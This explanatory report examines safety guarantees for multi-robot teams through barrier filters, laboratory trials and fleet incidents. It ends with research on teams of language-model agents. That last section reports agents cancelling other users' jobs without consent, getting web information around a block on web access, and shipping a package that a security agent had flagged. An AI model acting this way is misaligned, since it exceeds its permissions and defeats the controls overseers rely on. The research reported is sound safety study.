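Rates per robot can also make a team look safer than it is. Suppose each of 100 robots stays safe with probability 0.999, and so fails with probability 0.001. The probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities (the *union bound*), which here is 0.1. The team therefore stays safe with probability at least 0.90, whether or not the failures are independent. For 1,000 such robots, the sum is 1, so the bound only guarantees that the probability of staying safe is at least zero.

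In Kim and colleagues' test with 128 robots, a safety rate of 98.9 percent means that an average of 1.4 robots per run came too close to another robot. There were no obstacles, so each violation involved at least two robots. Violations may therefore have occurred in as many as 70 percent of the runs.

Counting each run of the whole team as one trial takes fewer runs than testing each robot's failure rate and combining the results with the union bound. To show with 95 percent confidence that a team of 100 has a collision in at most 1 percent of runs, an engineer needs 299 runs without a collision. With the union bound, the engineer would have to show that each robot fails in at most 0.01 percent of runs, which takes about 30,000 runs. But the result for the whole team applies only to teams of that size under similar conditions. If the runs are simulated, they also share any errors in the simulator,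 which more runs don't reduce.

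## Tests on physical robots

All runs in a given simulator have the same omissions. *The Robotarium* (2023) lists wheel slip, motor behavior, computing time, communication delays and sensor noise as common ones. Physical robots are subject to all of these at once.

### Other people's code on shared robots

The closest thing to a long test of barrier functions is the Robotarium, a Georgia Institute of Technology laboratory where outside users upload code and run it on real robots for free. Georgia Tech's *Robotarium* describes a 12-by-14-foot arena with up to 80 palm-sized wheeled robots. *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt, 2019) reports that many users' programs contain no collision avoidance.

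In the talk *Robotarium*, Egerstedt (2020) explained why standard collision avoidance didn't suit the laboratory. The robots are packed closely together, they can help each other avoid collisions, and the purpose of a user's code is unknown. A barrier filter works without that information because it only finds the safe command closest to the one the code sends.

*Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (Pickem, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the prototype runs users' code. A simulator first runs the submitted code and gives it a safety score, which is 1 if no robots collide. During the real run, an overhead camera tracks the robots while a central computer executes the code. About 20 times a second, a quadratic program adjusts the requested velocities to satisfy the barrier condition for every pair of robots and for the walls. Users whose code scores high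 enough may switch this filter off.

The robots can't move sideways, although the basic filter assumes they can. Emam and colleagues' version therefore controls a point 3 centimeters in front of the wheel axle. Turning the robot swings this point sideways, so it can move in any direction. Emam and colleagues also weighted the filter to favor turning a robot over slowing it down, which makes deadlocks less likely.

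The full laboratory opened in August 2017, by which time more than 100 research groups had used the prototype (THE Journal, *New Facility Enables Remote Users to Control Robot Swarms*, 2017). Three years later, Egerstedt counted more than 1,200 registered users, 40 percent of whom had never run an experiment, and over 100 peer-reviewed papers by outside groups. *The Robotarium* (Wilson, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2021) reports that users submitted 3,402 experiments in one year of autonomous operation. About 26 of these, or 0.76 percent, failed and needed a person's help to recover. This isn't a collision rate, because robots can touch and keep driving, and experiments can fail for other reasons.

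*The Robotarium* (2016) had promised "provable damage avoidance" even with malicious users, but Egerstedt recalls that lots of robots broke early on, including flying ones that fell out of the air. It is unclear how many broke with the filter on. In 2019, after thousands of experiments, staff still had to mark an experiment for a rerun when robots collided. Emam and colleagues blamed the collisions on disturbances that the proof left out, such as wheel slip and lost radio packets.

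### Repairing the filter

Emam and colleagues reproduced the problem with 22 robots that started on a circle and repeatedly drove to the opposite side, so their paths all crossed in the middle. The proof for the ordinary filter guarantees that robots always stay at least 12 centimeters apart, but at least one pair was closer than that for a total of 138 seconds.

A new filter then allowed for each wheel turning up to 5 radians per second faster or slower than commanded, a fifth of its top speed. This filter has to satisfy the barrier condition under the worst such error. Because the error enters the condition linearly, the worst case always has each wheel's error at one end of its range, so the computer needs to check only four combinations. With this margin, the robots never broke the limit. The average computing time per update rose only from 4.0 to 4.5 milliseconds.

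The margin requires robots to stay farther apart. An error of 5 radians per second in both wheels changes a robot's speed by 8 centimeters per second. With the settings used in the experiment, two robots facing each other would have to stop approaching when their centers were roughly 30 centimeters apart. If they got any closer, the filter would require them to back away. With the margin, therefore, standing still does not always satisfy every constraint, and in a crowd the program might have no solution.

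Some lost packets also cause larger errors than the margin allows. If a command to stop never arrives and a robot keeps driving at full speed, its wheel speed is off by 25 radians per second, five times the allowance.

The Robotarium has tested its filter on a much wider range of code than its own staff would have written. However, the conditions are mild. *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which used 20 of the robots, reports that they are 11 centimeters in diameter and move at up to 20 centimeters per second. Runs by outside groups can also be hard to interpret. *Navigating Robot Swarm Through a Virtual Tube with Flow-Adaptive Distribution Control* (2025) reports that ten robots drove through a ring-shaped corridor for 150 seconds without a collision. If the laboratory's filter was on, as it is by default, it may have helped the group's own controller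 prevent collisions.

### Smaller trials

The braking-based barrier function was tested on eight wheeled robots in 2017. Each robot's intended controller drove it straight toward its goal and ignored the other robots, so collisions were very likely without the filter. *Safe Certificate-Based Maneuvers for Teams of Quadrotors Using Differential Flatness* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) extended the approach to quadrotors.

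Four trials from 2026 cover a wider range of sensors and tasks. *Distributed 3D Leader-Follower Formation Control with Field-of-View Safety via Control Barrier Functions* uses a filter to keep a leading drone in its followers' view. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* flies a single drone among model trees and barrels. *CN-CBF* tests a learned barrier function on a delivery robot. *Distributed Motion Planning with Safety Guarantees for Self-Reconfiguring Robotic Boats* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Wang and colleagues) tests boats that dock with one another.

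| Robots | Source of position data | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 wheeled robots | Not stated | Swap places in a small space | All swapped places without a collision |
| 5 quadrotors | Motion capture, 50 times a second | One flies through a formation of the other four | No collision, whether the formation hovered or spun |
| 3 quadrotors | Motion capture | Two follow a leader and keep it in view | The follower with a filter succeeded, the one without failed |
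| 1 quadrotor | Motion capture, 240 times a second | Fly past nine obstacles | No collision in three flights |
| 1 delivery robot | Onboard laser scanner and stereo cameras | Avoid pedestrians | No collision, but the barrier function fell slightly below zero |
| 4 boats | Ultrasonic beacons and onboard motion sensors | Form a square, a line and a T | Formed all three, but some measured distances were too short |

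Only the delivery robot used its own sensors to detect what it had to avoid, and it wasn't part of a team. Its barrier function became negative because of noisy measurements and differences between the robot and its model. A small buffer added to the safety distance prevented a collision.

The boat trial took place in an indoor tank measuring 4 by 2.7 meters. The boats had to keep their centers at least 32 centimeters apart in transit and 18 centimeters apart while docking. Some measured distances fell below these limits. Some were under 21 centimeters, which is impossible for square boats with 21-centimeter sides, so those measurements must have been wrong. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues estimate the beacons' error at 2 to 3 centimeters and consider it the main cause of the apparent violations. The filter relied on the same beacons, so the measurements don't establish how close the boats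 actually came.

The boats combine the filter with a planner that looks two seconds ahead. In simulation, boats using the planner alone collided in every run. The filter alone prevented collisions, but the boats deadlocked in four of five runs with 16 boats and in all five with 25. With both, the boats completed every run with up to 25 boats. The filter alone was also enough to complete every simulated run with four boats. The tank trial used only four boats, so it is little evidence of whether the planner prevents deadlocks on water.

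In the 2017 quadrotor trial, the filter corrected a simulated trajectory, which the real drones then followed. The barrier proof therefore covers the planned paths, and the 25-centimeter safety distance had to allow for the drones' errors in following them. Wang and colleagues also proved that the filter always has a solution, but the proof does not limit how hard the drones may have to maneuver. In a simulated encounter between two drones, the solution required one to tilt by 70 degrees and produce 2.8 times the thrust needed to hover. Slowing the planned motion whenever a drone fell behind reduced the tilt to 25 degrees and the thrust to 1.2 times the hovering level.

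Trials of temporal logic methods, such as those by Chen and colleagues on 20 ground robots and by Lindemann and colleagues on TurtleBots, test whether the robots can carry out the moves in a plan. A computer can check without any robots that the plan satisfies its formula.

### What a laboratory supplies

Most of these trials took place in rooms that made several of the proof's assumptions nearly true. Motion-capture cameras measure where every robot is, including robots that another robot's sensors couldn't detect. The small drones in the leader-follower trial couldn't carry the sensors they needed, so the cameras supplied ideal measurements of their relative positions. At the Robotarium, a projector can display obstacles on the floor, and a central computer sends the robots the data they would get if they could sense those obstacles.

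Delay is also unusually short. Pickem and colleagues describe the delay for user code as negligible because the code runs on the laboratory's own server. Egerstedt reports that when researchers in Tokyo coordinated their robots with the Robotarium's, messages took 400 milliseconds for a round trip. A robot moving at 20 centimeters per second covers 8 centimeters in that time.

Laboratory floors are usually flat and clean, and engineers can measure each robot's size, speed and response before a trial. Moving obstacles may be equally well known. In a second test, *CN-CBF* used five quadrotors as obstacles for another drone. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that they flew between set waypoints so that their states would be accurately known. Even so, the drone collided when using two other barrier filters, and only the new filter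 prevented a collision.

### From continuous time to digital control

The basic invariance proof assumes that the filter acts continuously on exact, current positions. Emam and colleagues' improved proof still assumes that the computer solves its quadratic program at every instant. A real controller takes time to read its sensors and compute a command, and the motors take time to respond.

If robots can change velocity instantly, holding a command for T seconds is safe as long as γT ≤ 1, where γ is the gain. Using outdated positions is more dangerous than holding a command. Suppose two robots must stay 1 meter apart and the gain is 10. They start at rest 1.1 meters apart and approach each other as fast as the filter allows. If the computer updates their commands every tenth of a second using current positions, they never come closer than 1 meter. If it updates the commands continuously but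 uses positions that are a tenth of a second old, they end up about 0.95 meters apart.

More generally, if positions are τ seconds old, robots that approach as fast as permitted will break the limit when γτ exceeds about 0.37. Slow motors have a similar effect. If a motor needs τ seconds to make about 63 percent of a requested change in speed, the robots break the limit when γτ exceeds 0.25. A lower gain allows longer delays but makes the robots slow down earlier.

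If a robot repeats its last command when a packet is lost, it holds that command for longer. At 20 updates per second and a gain of 10, γT is normally 0.5. One lost packet raises it to 1, and two in a row raise it to 1.5, which is no longer safe.

Computing time can also differ greatly between simulation and hardware. For four simulated boats, a laptop with a fast solver took an average of 0.75 milliseconds per boat for each update. On the boats' own small computers, which used a slower solver, planning alone averaged 161 milliseconds, exceeded the 200-millisecond limit in 14 percent of cycles, and once took 640 milliseconds. The filter typically added another 32 milliseconds. These delays probably mattered little, because the boats moved at only about 4 centimeters per second and their filter had a gain of 1. The same computers would be poorly suited to faster boats with a higher gain.

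### What a trial without collisions shows

A successful trial shows that a method can run on real hardware and that its assumptions were good enough under the conditions of that trial. It gives much less evidence of how often the method fails. Three flights without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 63 percent, by the calculation in the previous section. The drone also took different paths on those three flights, although its planned route was the same, so repeating a trial doesn't repeat every condition that affects safety.

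A failure can be more informative, because one violation is enough to show that an assumption was false. Collisions during the Robotarium's routine operation led Emam and colleagues to develop a better filter. Experiments can also supply facts that a theory lacks. The air pushed down by one quadrotor can destabilize another below it, so Wang and colleagues flew one quadrotor over another to find the distance at which this happened, then built that distance into the barrier function.

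Noise sometimes helps, as when it kept Grover and colleagues' two robots out of a head-on deadlock. The same kind of noise can push robots past a safety limit, so good liveness results in a trial may be no evidence of safety.

A trial counts as evidence only if it ran under the conditions the researchers intended. If a drone was supposed to fly through a moving formation but the formation had stopped, for example, a flight without a collision would be evidence about an easier task. *RoboFACTS* (2026), a framework for designing multi-robot experiments, checks the recording of each trial and excludes any that fail. The paper compares the framework with six related systems and finds that none of them verifies a physical trial's stated conditions before counting it.

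## The record of deployed fleets

Deployed fleets run for years outside the controlled conditions of a laboratory. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, told California regulators that 829 of its cars had driven in one part of San Francisco within 11 hours. Baidu's Apollo Go service runs about 1,000 robotaxis in Wuhan, China, according to the motoring journalist Smy (2026).

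### How operators keep robots apart

In most large warehouses, a central server assigns routes and reserves stretches of floor so that no two robots hold the same stretch at once. This is a practical relative of multi-agent path finding, and it works only if the server's records of the robots' positions are correct. Operators also use fences or marked zones to separate robots from people, and they often give robots from different makers separate zones. O'Shei (2026), in *ISO 21423 opens the door for multi-vendor robot fleets*, notes that the usual alternative was to pay a specialist to connect the makers' fleet software.

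If these measures fail, the robot still has an emergency stop. A laser scanner covers a zone in front of the robot, and a separate safety circuit stops the motors when something enters the zone. Safety standards grade these circuits by how often they have dangerous failures, which are faults that would keep the stop from working when needed. A common grade, performance level d, allows fewer than one such failure per million hours. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 robots running around the clock would have one about every six weeks.

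A scanner zone sized for stationary obstacles such as shelves may be too short for another moving robot. The corridor robots need 2 meters to stop from top speed, so a 2-meter zone lets robot A stop before it hits a parked pallet. But if A and B meet head-on at top speed, they detect each other 2 meters apart and need a combined 4 meters to stop, so they collide while each is still moving at 1.4 meters per second. The traffic server therefore has to prevent such meetings.

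These safeguards use the same braking calculations and some of the same planning ideas as the methods in earlier sections, but they depend mainly on component ratings, testing and operating rules. None of the operators' statements about the incidents below mentions a barrier function, a temporal logic plan or a model checker. Companies publish little about their software, so this is weak evidence about what it contains. Mobileye, unusually, has published its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules.

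### Collision avoidance in the air

Aviation has gone further with formal proof. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems, to succeed TCAS, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Engineers compute a large table in advance by optimizing over a probabilistic model of encounters. In flight, the system looks up the current situation in the table and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

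In 2015, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues verified part of this design with KeYmaera, the prover used for the cruise control proof. For each type of advisory, they derived a region of states from which a pilot who follows it will avoid the other aircraft, assuming that the pilot responds as expected and the other aircraft flies straight. They compared these regions with the table and found cases where the version they examined gave an advisory that conflicted with their theorem. The proof covers the regions, so it supports the whole system only where the table agrees with them.

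In 2017, Katz and colleagues worked on an experimental version for drones that replaced the table with 45 neural networks of 300 units each, small enough to verify exactly. They proved several properties of individual networks, for example that a network never outputs a turn advisory in certain situations where no turn is needed.

### Who gives way

Two aircraft using TCAS exchange messages so that one climbs and the other descends. If both choose the same direction, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

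Mobile robots from different makers have lacked even a common way to exchange such messages. ISO 21423:2026, published on October 14, 2026, sets requirements for communication among industrial mobile robots, their fleet managers, and equipment such as elevators and automatic doors. O'Shei reports that robots can use it to transmit their position, speed and operating condition.

The standard doesn't appear to settle who gives way. ISO's (2026) description of its scope states that "there are no safety requirements" and excludes navigation requirements. O'Shei likewise argues that coordination still needs clear rules for yielding. If A and B come from different makers, A can use the standard to learn where B is and so keep a smaller margin for error. But A can rely on B to do half the braking only if B's maker has promised that it will. For now, the operator or the makers have to agree on that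 promise separately.

### A collision that became a fire

At Ocado's grocery warehouse in Erith, London, robots drive on top of a grid of storage bins. On July 16, 2021, three of them collided and started a fire. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records that about 800 staff evacuated, and that around 100 firefighters with 15 fire engines took until after two the next morning to bring it under control.

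Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) puts the damage at less than 1 percent of the grid and credits fire protection measures with limiting it, many of which followed a 2019 safety review. The company doesn't explain why the robots collided. The server may have had the wrong position for one of them, a robot may have failed to stop, or the plan itself may have been wrong, and each of these would break a different part of a safety guarantee.

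The fire shows that the damage from a collision depends on more than the collision itself. Under a specification that forbids contact, a scraped bumper and a burning battery count as the same violation. Ocado had also prepared for violations of that specification, which probably helped the warehouse resume filling orders the following week.

### Five hundred drones with the wrong file

On December 21, 2024, the company Sky Elements flew a light show with 500 small drones over a lake in Orlando, Florida. Drones collided soon after takeoff, many fell, and one struck a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes several errors in the setup:

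- Nobody had sent the drones the file containing their final flight paths.
- The position of the show was rotated by 7 degrees.
- The virtual fence around the show was set to 5 meters instead of the company's standard 1 meter.

A proof that the planned paths never cross would not have helped, because the drones weren't flying those paths. About five drones had initially failed to accept their launch data, so the crew rebooted the whole fleet. Afterward, every system showed green on all but two drones, which the crew removed. The green indicators evidently didn't confirm that each drone had the right file.

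The fence was supposed to limit the harm from other errors, but the same rotation moved it too close to the audience. A 7-degree rotation moves a point 100 meters from the center by about 12 meters. An independent measurement of the distance from the fence to the audience could have detected this, but a check that compared the drones' positions with the fence couldn't have.

Sky Elements proposed more setup time, more training, and a check by a second senior pilot before each show. These measures address the errors the NTSB described, although its findings are preliminary. Software could also compare a fingerprint of the file on each drone with that of the approved file and block the show from starting if they differ.

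### Two drones, one crane

On October 1, 2025, two Amazon delivery drones struck the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of NTSB records, gives the timeline for the first drone. Adam Report (2025), which reposted the NTSB's account, gives the second drone's departure, and a separate record in NTSB Reports (2025) gives its approximate time of impact.

| Time | Event |
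|---|---|
| 06:58 | Ground crew scans the area and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:49 | First drone strikes the crane |
| 09:56 | Second drone departs |
| About 09:58 | Second drone strikes the crane |

The failed assumption was that the area would stay clear between scans. Amazon's crews normally scanned once in the morning and again around midday, so a new crane could stand undetected for about five hours. The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane operator estimated the crane's height at 197 feet. Even if both figures were exact, the drones would have cleared the crane by only 3 feet.

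The second collision is more revealing because the second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first drone's data stopped. The accounts don't establish what Amazon's staff knew by then. A fleet can gain from its size if the loss of one member closes the route for the rest, but someone has to build that rule in. Amazon resumed deliveries in Arizona within days, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025).

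### When every car asks for help at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes waits for a remote worker to confirm that it can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for confirmation came faster than staff could answer them. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

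According to Waymo's later filing, the backlog began at about 5 p.m. and service was suspended at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. After over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The checks relied on cars rarely needing help at the same time. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once per hour of driving, and the staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour, so waits are short. If a blackout raises the rate to three requests per hour of driving, the system settles with about 400 cars driving and 400 waiting, and each car waits about 20 minutes for an answer. The real numbers aren't public. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote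 operators to cars.

Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who had examined Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure", not a software failure. The distinction is not so clear, because the rule that made the cars wait was part of their design. The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. A queue that handles requests in order of arrival could keep helping cars that are still blocked.

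Since the blackout, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Both changes let information about the fleet affect what each car does.

### Failures that a whole fleet shares

At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis also stopped in the road at once in Wuhan on the evening of March 31, 2026 (Reuters, 2026). Police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m. and attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure (Caixin Global, 2026). Four weeks later, regulators had halted new permits for autonomous vehicles, and Baidu had still not commented on the cause (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). It is therefore impossible to tell which assumption failed, or why most of the city's robotaxis seem to have been unaffected.

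On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some ran out of charge and blocked the road. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* adds that some had to be towed. The cars were stuck in the same traffic jam, and any plan to recharge them depended on passable roads.

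Statistics for single vehicles can hide this kind of risk. Suppose each of 1,000 cars stalls during one hour in every 10,000. If the stalls are independent, two cars rarely stall in the same hour, and 100 practically never do. If the stalls all have the same cause, the whole fleet stalls together about once every 14 months. Each car's record is the same in both cases. The union bound from the section on learned controllers also holds in both, but it limits only the chance that at least one car fails, not how many fail together.

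Fleets are prone to shared failures partly because their members are copies of one another. Because the robots were identical, researchers could verify teams of any size by checking a few robots, and one correction can fix every car overnight. But a fault in the shared software, map or server can reach every car. Laboratory trials rarely expose such failures, since they involve few robots and usually last minutes.

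### When stopping is the hazard

Many of the proofs in earlier sections treat a stopped robot as safe, but in San Francisco, stopped driverless cars delayed emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a disabled Waymo car that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and other Waymo cars that obstructed two fire responses. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, apparently mostly on hold. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that online videos showed other vehicles running into the backs of stalled robotaxis.

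A car that stops in a traffic lane may satisfy every distance requirement in its own specification. That an ambulance can eventually get through is a liveness property of the whole street, and it depends on where all the cars stop. Smith wants the industry standard for driving automation to set a minimum for what counts as a safe fallback. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't should not get the same classification as one that keeps driving safely or reaches an acceptable stopping place.

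A drone swarm may have no quick way to stop in the air. After the collisions in Orlando, the pilot considered pausing the show but judged it safer to let the remaining drones finish, because of the steps pausing required and the paths the drones would have to fly to return. They landed without further incident. A swarm's emergency procedure therefore needs its own proof or test that the drones can carry it out from wherever they are.

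### What the records leave out

Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how much the fleet operated. Ocado's statement doesn't give the number of robot journeys without a collision, so we can't tell from one fire whether its system is more or less safe than another. Waymo publishes its mileage, over 100 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025, which helps estimate how often its cars crash. But miles are the wrong measure for blackouts. All 829 cars were in the same power cut, so that evening was closer to one test of how the fleet handles a blackout than to 829 separate tests.

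Counts can also be misleading. Waymo reported about 1,500 stops in its filing, which came from at most 829 cars, but SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The city found 42 incidents in its own records, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and considers this an undercount because staff were busy with the emergency. Waymo released its total voluntarily but continues to claim confidentiality for such data elsewhere, so the city still doesn't know where each car stopped or for how long.

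Near misses are even harder to find. The NTSB declined to investigate a later Amazon drone incident in Texas that caused only minor damage, as Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports. A drone that passed a few feet from a crane without touching it might leave no public record. Operators may have logs of how often an emergency stop engaged or a vehicle came closer to something than its planned margin allowed. These logs could show that an assumption was failing before anyone got hurt, but outsiders seldom see them.

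## Teams of language-model agents: experiments and what carries over

Researchers who study teams of AI agents can record every step and repeat the same task dozens of times, whereas outsiders seldom see the logs of a robot fleet. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses each action and carries it out by calling a *tool*, such as a code editor, a calendar or a payment service. Agents on a team share budgets and files, much as robots share floor space.

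### When nobody checks the whole

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams did better on business goals but adhered less closely to the values developers try to train into the models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then looked for the cause. The researchers gave the same assignments to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders who couldn't message one another. All nine agents ran on the same model. The researchers repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically running each model about 30 times in each arrangement.

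One assignment was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, and discharging one costs $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. In the test set, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. No program could meet both goals, so each run shows which goal the agents gave up.

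With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. The second assignment was a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this assignment, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A test of a single agent, or of a team on one task, is therefore weak evidence of how a team will do on another task.

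Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A language model read the transcripts and recorded three behaviors: whether any agent tested the whole program, whether any noticed that it missed sick patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Single agents' detection rate was 24 points higher than teams' overall, but only 4 points higher among runs with the same record on these behaviors. This is a correlation, and the model that labeled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. In the recommender task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

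Changing how the team was organized gives stronger evidence. When the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to edit any file, the finished programs caught 26 percentage points more of the sepsis cases. When the manager also wrote a safety document before dividing the work, the gain was 32 points. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Like the distance between two robots, the share of cases caught is a property of the whole system, so a coder who looks at only one module can't check it.

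### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

In those experiments, all the agents worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different users. In each of its 77 scenarios, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers needed fixes merged before a release deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, or friends placed a group order or booking. Either one agent handled every user's request, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could send messages. The table gives average results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

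| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One per user, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for 4 or 8 users |
| Release deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 95% |

Each setting needed a different repair. For the computing budget, the repair was an extra agent that led the team and ranked jobs by value. For the release, the agents received the manager's order of priority, and the lead dropped the least important fix. At the clinic, instructions not to send urgent patients elsewhere produced most of the improvement.

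The causes also differed. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. Agents running some other models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did this.

For group orders and bookings, the single agent honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Communication was part of the problem. In at least 94 percent of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order or booking, but in only 47 to 67 percent the request was in the text that agent's model was working from. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule in the ordering software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this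 rule, 73 percent of Opus 5's failed cases succeeded, compared with 46 percent in a rerun without it.

The comparison favors the single agent, which sees every user's request at once. Users who don't trust one another may not accept a shared agent, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces won't always have a team lead.

Identical agents also have trouble choosing different actions, like two identical robots at a doorway. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. With one model, they completed an average of 5.1 jobs when all nine saw the same number in their instructions and 7.3 when each saw a different one. The overall mix of choices barely changed, but different numbers spread those choices more evenly within each group. Different numbers didn't help with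 another model, whose agents made the same choice whatever number they saw.

### Catalogs of failures

Cemri and colleagues (2025) built what *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes as the first catalog of multi-agent failures based on real runs. They annotated more than 1,600 runs from seven software frameworks and found 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped into faulty specifications, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of results. Most of these failures show up as an unfinished task or a wrong answer. *When Errors Become Narratives* catalogs failures that set off no alarm in a working system and were discovered hours or months later. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) builds a separate catalog for each system from its own runs, on the grounds that a general list can't cover that system's particular tools and roles.

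*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to agents that act for different people or companies and can't see one another's files. It identifies 20 kinds of failure from more than 2,500 runs, and reports no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Some agents that learned of a problem couldn't stop it. In one software release, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", and the release agent shipped it anyway. The scenarios were meant to expose failures, so they don't show how common each kind is in practice.

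### Which of the robots' assumptions hold

Most of the robot guarantees need a known model of how actions change the world, a measurable state, a safe set that someone can write down, limited actions, and a filter on every robot. Software agents meet some of these conditions better than robots do and others much worse.

A model of a ledger or database is exact. A payment of $150 from an account holding $200 leaves $50, with no equivalent of wheel slip. But there is no exact model of what a customer will do after reading an agent's email. The language model is also far too large to verify exactly, but this matters less because a safety filter's proof doesn't depend on the controller whose actions it filters.

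Software can also read balances and files exactly, though an agent may be working from an old copy. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested agents on simulated telephone support in which something silently undid a change the agent had made. Agents scored 0.07 out of 1 when software only checked each call against the rules, and 1.00 when it also tracked the change and notified them. Other parts of the state, such as what a user really wants, have no reliable measurement.

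A safe set is easy to write down for spending, access and the order of actions. Operators can also test some outcomes. For example, an operator could refuse to release any sepsis program that misses more than 5 percent of cases in a test set. But if the test set has only 28 cases, a program that catches them all could still miss up to 10 percent of cases in general, by the calculation used earlier for safe runs. Turning "treat customers fairly" into a safe set would require a long list of debatable choices.

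Robots and software agents differ most in the actions they can take. Barrier functions work because robots have a top speed, so danger approaches gradually and leaves time to brake. A software agent can delete a database with one command, so the filter has to check each action fully before it takes effect. The filter can usually hold a command until the check finishes, which is impossible with a moving vehicle. An agent that may run any code has practically unlimited actions, so a check for known dangerous commands can miss a deletion written another way. An engineer can limit these actions by offering only a few narrow tools, such as "refund this order".

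A company can put a filter on its own agents but not on everyone else's, though it can often put one on the resource instead. A payment server can reject any request that breaks a rule, whoever sends it, while a warehouse floor can't keep a robot off. Filtering at the server works only if agents can't get around it. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents without web access get information from the web by other routes.

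### Rules that software can enforce

Where these assumptions hold, engineers can use the same temporal logic as for robots.

| Rule | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A may never publish | G ¬publish_A |
| Exclusive access | A and B never edit the file at once | G ¬(edit_A ∧ edit_B) |
| Order | No order details before the customer is identified | (¬details U identified) ∨ G ¬details |
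| Budget | Spending never exceeds $1,500 | G (spent ≤ 1,500) |

The third formula has the same form as the rule that kept robot B out of the loading dock until A reached the panel, except that it also allows the customer never to be identified. All four formulas are safety properties, so software can enforce them by blocking any action that would cause a violation. If every rule only forbids actions, an agent can satisfy them all by doing nothing, so it can't get caught between two rules as robot A did between B and C. Blocking can't enforce a liveness property, such as a requirement that every customer eventually gets an answer.

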